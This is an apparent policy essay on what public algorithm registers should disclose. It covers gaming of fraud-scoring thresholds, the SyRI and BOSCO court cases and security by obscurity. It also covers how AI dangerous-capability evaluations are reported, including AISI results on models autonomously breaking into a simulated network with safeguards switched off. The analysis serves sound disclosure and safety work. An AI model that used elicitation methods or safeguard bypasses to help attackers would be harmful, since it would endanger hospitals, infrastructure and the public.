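Details that help an investigator trace a fault could also help a claimant avoid a check or a hacker choose a target. The risk depends on how much the entry reveals. Some entries reveal little more than a system's existence. Others name its features, the data it takes into account, such as a person's age or how long she held her last job. The most sensitive details are the code and the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. UWV's entry for its unemployment scan names some of the features but gives no weights or threshold.

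Knowing that a fraud scan exists is of little use to cheats. They probably assume that the agency checks claims somehow, and learning that software helps choose which claims to check may even deter them. A complete register might help them more by showing which agencies have no scan. Naming a commercial product gives hackers some help, because they can look up its known flaws. But the serious arguments for secrecy concern a system's features, thresholds and code.

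### When it pays to change a score

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning research on people who change their data to get a better decision. Its central assumption is that a person will change a feature if they gain more from the change than they lose by making it.

Suppose a benefits agency scores each claim from 0 to 100 and checks those above 60. Avoiding a check is worth €100 to a claimant, and lowering her score costs her €20 per point, for example in time spent on false paperwork. If she knows the threshold, she gains by cheating when her score is less than five points above it, because lowering it by five points would cost her the full €100.

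| True score | Points to lose | Cost | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1 | €20 | €80 |
| 63 | 3 | €60 | €40 |
| 65 | 5 | €100 | €0 |
| 67 | 7 | €140 | −€40 |

Researchers write the same rule more generally. A person whose true data is x presents the data u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u), where f(u) is 1 if the decision favours her and −1 if it doesn't, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x into u. A favourable decision is therefore worth 2 more than an unfavourable one, so nobody will make a change that costs more than 2.

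Now suppose the agency keeps the threshold secret, and claimants think it is equally likely to be 50 or 60. The claimant with 63 can still get down to 60 for €60, but she thinks this has only a 50% chance of saving her from a check. It is therefore worth €50 to her on average, and she leaves her score alone. Among claimants above 60, cheating now pays only for those less than two and a half points over. Secrecy has halved that range, but it has also created some waste, because a claimant with 52, whom the agency was never going to check, now has a reason to spend €40 on getting down to 50.

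The cost of each point matters as much as secrecy does. If it were €200 instead of €20, only claimants less than half a point above the threshold would cheat, even if the agency published everything. Some features are hard to fake because they are in the past or because somebody else holds the record. UWV discloses that its scan considers how long a claimant's longest job lasted. She can't lengthen a job she has left, and a lie might conflict with her employer's records, so publishing this feature is fairly safe. If a scan looked at the wording of her resignation letter, publishing that feature would be riskier, because she could rewrite the letter in minutes.

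An agency may even want people to respond to some of the features a model uses. If restaurant owners learn that broken fridges affect which restaurants a model selects for hygiene inspections, some of them will repair their fridges. Their scores will improve because their kitchens have become safer.

Features that are hard to fake do less to deter organised fraud. A gang with a supply of stolen identities doesn't have to fake a work history, because it can pick identities whose histories already produce low scores. It also makes sense for a gang with 500 claims to file to spend €2,000 working out a secret threshold, while it wouldn't for one claimant who would save €100.

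### When secrecy hurts the system's owner

An agency that expects cheating can allow for it by lowering the threshold, in the example from 60 to 55. A claimant with a true score of 59 would then find it worth paying €80 to lose four points, but a claimant with 61 would not find it worth paying €120 to lose six. The agency would therefore check the same claims as if nobody had cheated. But claimants between 55 and 60, who did not deserve a check, would have to pay to avoid one.

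This correction works only if claimants know about it. If the agency keeps the new threshold secret, an honest claimant with 57 does nothing and gets an unnecessary check. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this kind of mistake. They took a rule designed to withstand gaming and compared its error rate when people have to guess the rule with its error rate when the owner publishes it:

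price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a published rule

If the price is positive, the owner makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret.

The study measured the price of opacity using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. Its model used six features that applicants could change, such as their available credit and the number of inquiries on their credit file. Some simulated applicants knew the rule exactly, while others had to infer it from a limited number of earlier applications and their outcomes. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few examples, and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096, far more than a real applicant is likely to see.

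Secrecy also hurt good applicants. When they had few examples to learn from, the secret rule rejected roughly half of those whom the published rule would have correctly approved. Some changed the wrong features, and others wrongly concluded that they couldn't get approved. Secrecy particularly disadvantaged people with few contacts on the platform, because they had less to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research that also found that unfair results can arise when groups have unequal access to past decisions.

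These findings don't mean that every agency should publish its thresholds. Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants' behavior rather than observing real applicants. They also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, meaning that secrecy helped the system's owner. Most importantly, their published rule was already designed to allow for gaming. An agency whose model was not would have to redesign it before counting on the same benefit.

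*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is more favourable to openness. Its economic model shows that a firm can gain from publishing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, and that the algorithm's predictions may even improve. This is because a published rule can encourage people to invest in the features the firm cares about. The result can hold even if the secret algorithm relied mainly on features that merely correlate with the outcome and cost almost nothing to change. The costly-to-fake test is a sensible guide to what is safe to publish, but it may therefore be too cautious. Wang and colleagues also found that the people assessed by the algorithm do not always benefit from openness, possibly because they have to spend more to keep up with one another.

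An earlier study, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016), takes the opposite view, starting from the premise that openness puts the designer at a disadvantage when people are strategic. It measures this disadvantage by dividing the designer's cost with a published algorithm by the cost with a secret one. The two studies disagree largely because Akyol and colleagues assume that people can game an algorithm only if it is published, whereas Ghalme and colleagues assume that people will try to work out a secret rule and game it poorly.

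Which assumption is more realistic depends on how much people can learn from past decisions. Loan applicants find out whether the lender approved them, and can compare their results. In Germany, campaigners collected credit reports from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the secret scoring formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. A benefit claimant has less information. She may never learn that a scan scored her claim, and because UWV also checks some claims at random, she can't infer from a check that the scan picked her. Keeping weights secret therefore probably protects a fraud scan better than it protects a credit score.

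### SyRI and the secret risk model

Two governments have had to defend such secrecy in court. In the Dutch case, a coalition of civil society groups sued the state over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), a legal instrument that let the government combine data from several public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes.

The ministry said the system compared a very limited set of data, while the coalition said the system built risk profiles from a very large one. According to the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state*, an interview published before the ruling, the state kept the risk model secret from both the coalition and the judges. It gave the usual reason, that people who knew the indicators could game the system by adjusting their behaviour.

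In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such an intrusion into people's privacy. The ruling did not forbid SyRI or similar systems altogether, so the government could have tried again with a better law.

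The state may have been right that claimants would adjust their behaviour to game the system, and the judges did not have to decide that question. But this fear did not justify hiding the model from the court, which could have examined it in private. A public entry could also have settled part of the dispute at little risk by listing the categories of data SyRI combined. That would have shown whether the set was small or large without revealing any indicator or weight. It would not have fixed the problems with the law, however, and readers would have had to trust the ministry's description.

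### BOSCO and the source code

The Spanish dispute over a program called BOSCO was mainly about hacking. BOSCO decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, BOSCO checks them against official records, and the company sees a green or a red flag. Applicants who do not meet the conditions get no specific reasons.

BOSCO had refused the discount to some people who were entitled to it, according to *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) by Civio, a non-profit newsroom that monitors public institutions. Civio reported errors affecting widows, and found that the program asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. In September 2018, Civio requested the program's technical specification, test results and source code.

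The ministry first claimed that even the specification was too dangerous to release. Spain's transparency council rejected this claim in 2019 because the ministry had given almost no argument for it. The government then handed over a description of what the program does and how, along with a set of test cases. Both documents provide much more detail than a typical register entry. But the council let the ministry withhold the code as its intellectual property, and Civio went to court.

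In court, the government made a more detailed security argument. A senior IT official warned that an attacker could search the code for a "zero-day" flaw, which is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. The attacker might then get into BOSCO's database, which records whether an applicant has a disability or is a victim of gender violence, and from there into other databases. The official also warned that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or its name to send phishing messages. Two lower courts accepted the argument, the second in April 2024.

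Spain's Supreme Court overturned the lower courts' decisions in September 2025. In Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the judges accepted the factual finding, which they had no power to reopen, that releasing the code carried some risk. But they objected that the lower courts had never weighed this risk against the public interest in seeing the code. The government had relied on a report by Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which concluded that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any program more severe. The judges thought the generality of this conclusion weakened the government's case, because if a risk common to all software justified secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the source code of any public system.

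The judges also thought that openness could improve security. Officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and outsiders may notice flaws that the officials missed. The judges cited as a precedent Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose source code Spain published during the pandemic.

The importance of BOSCO's decisions favored disclosure. The discount protects poor and vulnerable households, and a mistake in the program affects everyone in the same position. Spain had no independent authority to check such software. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that the government's description of the program was not enough, because only the code would show whether BOSCO followed the law.

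The judgment is persuasive against blanket claims about security. It is less useful for judging how safe it would be to publish BOSCO's code to the world, because the government has to give the code only to Civio. When discussing intellectual property, the judges suggested precautions such as a signed promise to limit use of the code or a duty of confidentiality. Both the hope that outsiders will find and report flaws and the fear that attackers will exploit them are predictions.

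Gaming was less of a concern because the conditions for the discount, such as the income limit, are already in published regulations. SyRI's indicators, by contrast, were not public. Publishing code that applies known legal rules helps a cheat much less than publishing code that searches for suspicious patterns.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after requesting it, according to its review of that year. The newsroom also belongs to a coalition that wants a mandatory national register of algorithms. A register would let people get basic facts without suing, though it would not normally give them source code.

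### Obscurity as a defence

Spain's lower courts treated hiding the code as a safeguard in itself. Security specialists call this security by obscurity, and most distrust it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communications system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

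Hall and colleagues grant that obscurity can help, because a well-built system is harder to attack if the attacker also has to work out its design. But relying on secrecy as the main protection gives the owner a false sense of security, since the flaws are still there for someone to find. Openness lets more people look for flaws, but it helps only if they do look and the developers fix what they find. A small agency's program may attract few volunteers.

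In the 2000s, organisations published datasets with the names removed, including people's Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify anyone in them. Researchers then showed how to identify people from the data. Their published attacks persuaded many organisations to be more careful and led to better methods of protecting privacy, but nobody could withdraw the data that was already public. A register has the same problem, because deleting a harmful field doesn't remove the copies that people have made. If an agency leaves a field out, it can still add it later if it turns out to be harmless.

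The case against obscurity is weaker for AI in two respects. First, weaknesses in a model are often hard to repair. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and send out an update. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned in training, so there may be no faulty line to correct, and retraining may not remove the weakness. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may for this reason resemble biosecurity more than computer security. The rules for disclosing software flaws generally assume that a fix will come. If it doesn't, publishing a weakness gives attackers a lasting advantage.

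The level of detail matters most in fields on known flaws. Publishing that a council chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers warns its users and gives an attacker no information he couldn't discover in an afternoon. But publishing the wording that makes the chatbot reveal other people's records would be dangerous for as long as the wording worked. The council should take such a chatbot offline until it has fixed the problem, because someone else could find the wording even if the register omits it.

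The other difference between AI and computer security is gaming. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A fraud scan can become less accurate simply because people know what it measures. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. Encryption, for example, works just as well when everyone knows the method, because the user keeps a separate key secret. They still see important benefits in disclosing what a system measures, because outsiders need to know this to assess it properly for bias.

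An agency could publish the features its system uses but keep the exact weights and threshold secret, much like a cryptographic key, and change them from time to time so that any leaked copy soon went out of date. This would work best for features that are hard to fake. It would do little for a scan that depended on one answer that was easy to fake, because people would change that answer whatever its weight.

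### Looking for actual harm

The warnings about gaming and hacking described so far are predictions, as are the reassurances experts gave New York's council. Neither shows whether anyone has used a register entry to evade or attack a system.

Cases in which a register entry helped someone game or attack a system would be hard to recognise. A claimant who evades a scan looks just like an honest one. An attack is more likely to leave traces, but investigators would still have to show that the hacker found the target through the register rather than through a procurement notice or the vendor's customer list. An agency that has never traced an evasion to its entry therefore cannot conclude that the entry has never helped anyone evade the system.

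Random checks are a better test. Suppose an agency checks some low-scoring claims at random and finds rule-breaking in 4% of them. It then publishes a longer list of features, and a year later the figure has risen to 7%. This would suggest that more cheats were getting past the scan, especially if the figure had not changed for a similar scan with no public entry. UWV may already have much of the data it needs from its random checks. It could first publish a feature that is hard to fake, then measure the effect before deciding whether to publish the next one.

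Systems whose workings outsiders have already made public could also provide evidence. In 2025 Civio launched an online simulator of the risk table that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 when deciding on temporary release. Anyone can now see how the table works. If the table's scores became less accurate after the launch, that would support the concern that disclosure helps people game a system, although prisoners and their lawyers may already have known much of this.

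## Whether publishing capability test results helps misuse

If a claimant learns too much about how an agency scans benefits claims, the agency may pay out money it doesn't owe. A register entry could do far more damage if it helped someone spread a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network.

AI developers already describe their tests for dangerous capabilities in the reports they release with new models, and government institutes publish results of their own. A register could copy these results or link to them, so its designers need to know which details are safe to publish anywhere.

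### What the tests measure

Developers test for dangerous abilities in three main ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Only this comparison directly measures uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from the model.

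A benchmark score is more indirect evidence of whether a model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer worried about a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree who want to make a dangerous pathogen. Such people often lack laboratory skills, so the developer tests whether the model can find mistakes in virology experiments. Undergraduates score 60% on the test. If the model scores lower, the developer has strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping someone in a real laboratory.

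Scores also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance from a model. Testers may reword the instructions, give the model tools or let it use more computing power. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

To test hacking ability, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on the time a human expert would need. It calls this an inexact guide to performance because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

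### What attackers, defenders and regulators learn

An attacker choosing a model can already consult public rankings. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, for example, ranks models by hacking ability on a "Cyber Weapon Index". A register that repeated such a ranking would be at most an attention hazard, because it could only draw attention to information that is already public.

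An attacker may also want to know which tasks a model can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model succeeded on 63% of easy hacking challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but on none in the top "elite" category. These results are a rough guide to where the model is worth trying, but an attacker with access could learn more by giving it the task he has in mind.

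Details of elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, are more dangerous to publish than the results alone. A malicious user could apply them to get more out of a model he already has, and the same technique may work on others. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a paper on sharing between governments, warns that these methods could help people misuse current or future models. It adds that leaked results could steer malicious people towards lines of research they would otherwise have thought unpromising.

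From published test results, defenders mainly learn how much time they have to prepare. The strongest models are usually closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can apply safeguards. Models that anyone can download reach similar abilities some months later, without comparable safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability. By mid-2026, they had reached the level of the best closed models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder. A hospital that reads about a closed model's abilities therefore has a few months to fix its network before attackers can run a similar model on their own computers. The hospital needs to know what kinds of network the model can break into, but not the prompts the testers used.

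Regulators can compare published test results with the limits set by the developer or by law, but a confidential registry like the one McKernon and colleagues proposed would serve them just as well.

### The three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that develop frontier models, sorts the contents of a biological test report into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important suppliers. Tier 3 is only for those responsible for making the model safe, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. The forum recommends sharing an item more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard.

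| Tier | Item | What the report would share | Does it depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | What the test investigates, without hazardous detail | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | The field and perhaps the sub-field, such as virology | Sub-field only |
| 1 | Methods in outline | The type of test and, for a benchmark, one example question with hazardous parts removed | No |
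| 1 | Public benchmark methods | Everything | No |
| 1 | Participants | Their biological expertise and experience with the model | Level of detail only |
| 1 | Models tested | Their names | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Low-risk examples | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis method | How the testers calculated the results | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Accuracy, human performance and overall risk level | Yes |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | Everything | No |
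| 1 | Limitations | Possible bias, weak statistics and similar problems | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Who might carry out an attack, and how | Yes |
| 2 | Detailed methods | The full design, including sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis | What the results imply about real-world risk | Yes |
| 2 | Model enhancements | Ways of getting more from the model | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | How to exploit a particular model | Yes |
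| 3 | Training data | The data that made the model better at biology | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Unpublished test material | No |

Tier 1 is meant to let outsiders judge whether a test was any good, so they need to know, for example, whether the participants were biologists or beginners and how well people did on the same questions. AISI has published findings at about this level. Its first report on AI trends said models now far surpass PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The public can learn from this that the risk is growing, without an attacker learning which laboratory step to ask about.

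In Tier 2, a full threat model would help experts check whether a test covers the right dangers, but it could also help someone plan an attack. The forum would keep threat models for the most severe attacks mostly private, even from trusted contacts. Experts disagreed most about model enhancements. Many wanted developers to publish them, because other researchers cannot interpret or reproduce a score without knowing how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's capabilities. The forum did not find enough agreement to recommend this, so it suggests publishing how many hours testers spent, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

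Tier 3 secrecy can be temporary. Developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, they could tell a trusted network that a model is exploitable without naming the model or the method.

### Why the most dangerous findings may stay hidden

Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the result, and the forum's footnotes allow a result to limit the detail in two more. Suppose two developers run the same unpublished test. The first finds that its model cannot help with any step in making a pathogen, and publishes the score, several tasks and its reasoning. The second finds that its model helps with every step, and publishes only a risk level of "high". The public would then know far less about the dangerous model than about the other one.

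Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should be more transparent when they claim that a model lacks an ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. For a single finding, it is reasonable to withhold the details of a successful test, because an attacker could use them.

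However, developers would usually classify their own results, and an outsider could not tell whether a bad result was withheld because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI companies' existing promises offer little reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against risk management practice in other industries, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies qualified important commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that a company broke them.

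Secrecy could also reveal the result, as Bostrom's warning about concealment implies, because attackers may take a report with few details as a sign that the model is dangerous. The forum recommends that developers normally publish the overall risk level, which avoids part of this problem because the missing details would then reveal little more.

The forum's advice is also unclear about models that are already publicly available. The forum says evaluators should name these models so that outside security experts can help fix them, but elsewhere it says they should not publish a model's name if the model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a vulnerability. Naming a model that people can download would be especially risky because the developer cannot repair the copies that others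 already have.

Outside evaluators could tell readers whether a report omits something important without revealing the dangerous finding itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would state whether anything removed was important to their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

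### STREAM and what company reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues start from the opposite default. Their standard, STREAM, lists what a developer should publish about a chemical or biological benchmark and asks for a substitute wherever publication would be dangerous. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, in six groups:

- the threat that the test concerns
- how the testers built and graded it
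- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or another point of comparison performed
- what the developer concluded

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well with a dangerous model or a poor test if the report let readers see the problem.

The developer can redact the sensitive parts of an answer. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question that asks for a way to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the characteristic to be enhanced and the laboratory steps, which leaves nothing useful to someone trying to make a weapon. A reader can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol of several hundred words and is about average in difficulty for the test.

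If redaction is not enough, the developer can give the details to an independent body such as AISI, which confirms in the model report that it has received them. The developer loses no points for leaving them out. This arrangement addresses the concern about self-classification better than the forum's tiers do, because someone outside the company has to see the withheld details. It still depends on that body's expertise and independence.

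Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Merging the alternative criteria left 23. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusions.

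Fear of misuse may explain some of these gaps. The researchers suggest that developers might have withheld questions and elicitation methods because attackers could use them. They also mention commercial value and the risk that future models would learn published questions in training, which would spoil the test. The risk of misuse is a weak reason for not saying which results would have changed a conclusion, since developers could do so without disclosing any biology. Reed and colleagues think that some companies avoid firm conditions because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together.

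Other omissions had no security value. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts, although expert scores for the same or similar tests were available. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer. On a harder version that asked for every correct answer, the test's designers later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, an improvement that readers of OpenAI's report could easily have missed.

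The review covers only three reports, all of which predate the standard. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so newer reports may do better. They also chose companies that were already relatively open, and some competitors had published no report on their leading models.

### What governments tell one another

A result that is too dangerous to publish may still be useful to other governments. Thurnherr considered what the British and American institutes should share with a then-new international network of similar bodies. She wanted them to share by default their testing standards, their definitions of an incident and their software for running tests. Under her proposal, they would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for models already on the market. They would normally withhold results for unreleased models, access to those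 models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, though they might share some of this with close allies.

Thurnherr worried about leaks, and also that companies would stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets, because the institutes relied heavily on voluntary access. The second concern would matter less if the law required companies to share.

Under this arrangement, a country with no frontier developer would usually learn about a dangerous ability only after attackers could use the model. Its hospitals and power companies would face the same problem with less time to prepare.

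### The UK cyber results for GPT-6 Astra

The British institute AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range without human help. Zero Energy simulates a well-protected company network, and its builders did not plant a way in. They spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

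GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI also reported that the successful models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI was open about the test's limits. The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

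The version that AISI tested, which an attacker would want most, was not released to the public. Success rates, running times and prices contain no instructions for an attack. They also reveal little about which model to choose, because OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", when it launched the model about two weeks earlier. Publication may still have encouraged some attackers because, as Thurnherr points out, knowing what a model could do gives malicious people a reason to seek unauthorised access to it. An attacker who reads that the unrestricted model can break into a protected network for $168 has more reason to steal it or to look for ways around its safeguards.

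Defenders used the result the same day, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The figures also show how quickly the danger is growing. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI range, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. A manager deciding whether to pay for better security this year or next can use that comparison without knowing how either model got in.

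Anyone, including a regulator, can also check the result against the company's own threshold. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The AISI test provides little evidence about the first condition, because it used one simulated network, but it is good evidence for the second. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models. In this case, the public did learn about a very dangerous finding, and a government institute rather than the developer published the details.

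### A rule for deciding what to publish

The arguments so far fit into a simple rule. A register should publish a field if

B + D > Δp × H

B is the benefit to the public, such as being able to check a company's claims about safety. D is the help defenders get. H is the harm a successful attack would do. Δp is how much publishing the field in the register raises the probability of such an attack. If attackers already know the information or could easily discover it, Δp is close to zero, however dangerous the model is.

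Suppose, with invented numbers, that a register field is worth $2 million to the public and $8 million to defenders, and that an attack would do $10 billion of harm, including a money value for deaths and injuries.

| Added probability of an attack | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $9.9 million | Publish |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $9 million | Publish |
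| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $0 | Either |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | −$90 million | Withhold |

The added probability varies a thousandfold in the table, and the right decision changes with it. Better estimates of the benefits would not settle the decision, because doubling both would move the break-even point only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The harm is also uncertain, and a pandemic could cost far more than $10 billion. But the potential harm is much the same for every field about the same dangerous ability, whereas the added probability differs greatly between an overall risk level and a working method for bypassing safeguards. The added probability therefore determines which fields a register can publish.

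The rule also has to allow for sharing with a limited group. Suppose sharing the field only with vetted defenders produced $7 million of benefit and added a tenth as much risk as publication. If publication raised the probability of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it would have no net benefit, while restricted sharing would be worth $6 million. Publication would be the better choice only if it raised that probability by less than about 1 in 3,000. A field can therefore pass the basic test and still belong in the forum's second tier.

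### What is known about the added probability

There is no agreed way to calculate Δp. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods for modelling risks from AI. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor might fail and giving each a probability. That is much harder for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything. Researchers have written detailed scenarios of catastrophic misuse, but have few methods for estimating how likely each one is. Existing methods for cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly.

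These problems affect estimates of the total risk of misuse. Estimating how much one published field adds to that risk is even harder, so a committee that put a number on Δp today would be relying mostly on its members' judgement.

Hacking provides some indirect evidence. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new. This suggests that typical attackers care more about price and easy access than about which model has the highest score, so publishing the scores of the most expensive closed models may add little risk. Scores for downloadable models could be more useful to attackers, because a ranking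 would help them choose among models they can run without supervision.

That evidence covers ordinary attackers. The worst harm would probably come from a few unusually determined people, who may read test reports much more carefully.

The timing of the rise in attacks also does little to show whether publishing the results helped attackers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 3 November experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. AISI had published its results for Claude Mythos Preview more than six months earlier. The number of attacks alone cannot show whether attackers took months to act on those results or ignored them and waited for cheaper tools.

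Counting attacks is impractical in biology, because they are so rare that even a tenfold increase in their probability could go unnoticed for decades. Attempts at misuse are a more practical measure, because developers can see what people ask their closed models to do. They could compare the number of suspicious requests before and after a test result is published, and look for requests that copy a published task. They would have to publish the result some weeks after the model's launch, because the launch attracts curious users who could also raise the count. Developers would also miss anyone who used a downloaded model, so a flat count would be only partly reassuring.

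## What clinical trial registration shows

AI registers are too new to show how often a published entry helps a competitor or an attacker. Public registers of clinical trials have existed for more than two decades, and they too depend on companies that would prefer to keep some fields secret.

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, often by comparing patients who receive it with patients who receive a placebo. Ideally, the company or institution responsible for the trial (the sponsor) files a register entry before the first patient joins. In it, the sponsor states what it will test, on how many people, and how it will judge whether the treatment works.

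### Why sponsors should register in advance

Registration helps to expose two practices that can make a useless drug look effective. One is leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. On average one will, and if only that team publishes, doctors will read that the drug works. If a register lists all 20 trials, doctors can ask what happened to the other 19.

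The other practice is changing the outcome, meaning the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on each of ten unrelated measures, the chance that it looks effective on at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Researchers who pick the measure after seeing the data could therefore report a success two times in five. If they must name the primary outcome in advance, readers can compare the register entry with the published article.

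In 1986 John Simes combined the results of chemotherapy trials for ovarian cancer and got a different answer from the published trials than from the registered ones, which included unpublished trials. He called for an international register, but it took a scandal to get one, as Fernández-González recounts in *Registering transparency* (2023). A trial of the antidepressant Paxil in young people ended in 1998, and an internal company memo that year advised against disclosing the negative results. The memo called it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the drug had not been shown to work. The article that appeared in 2001 concluded that Paxil was effective and well tolerated, although one of its tables included data on suicide risk. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for fraud. The company settled and agreed to post its trials and their results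 online.

An entry that merely announced this trial would have done little good, since everyone could read the article. Readers also needed the full results.

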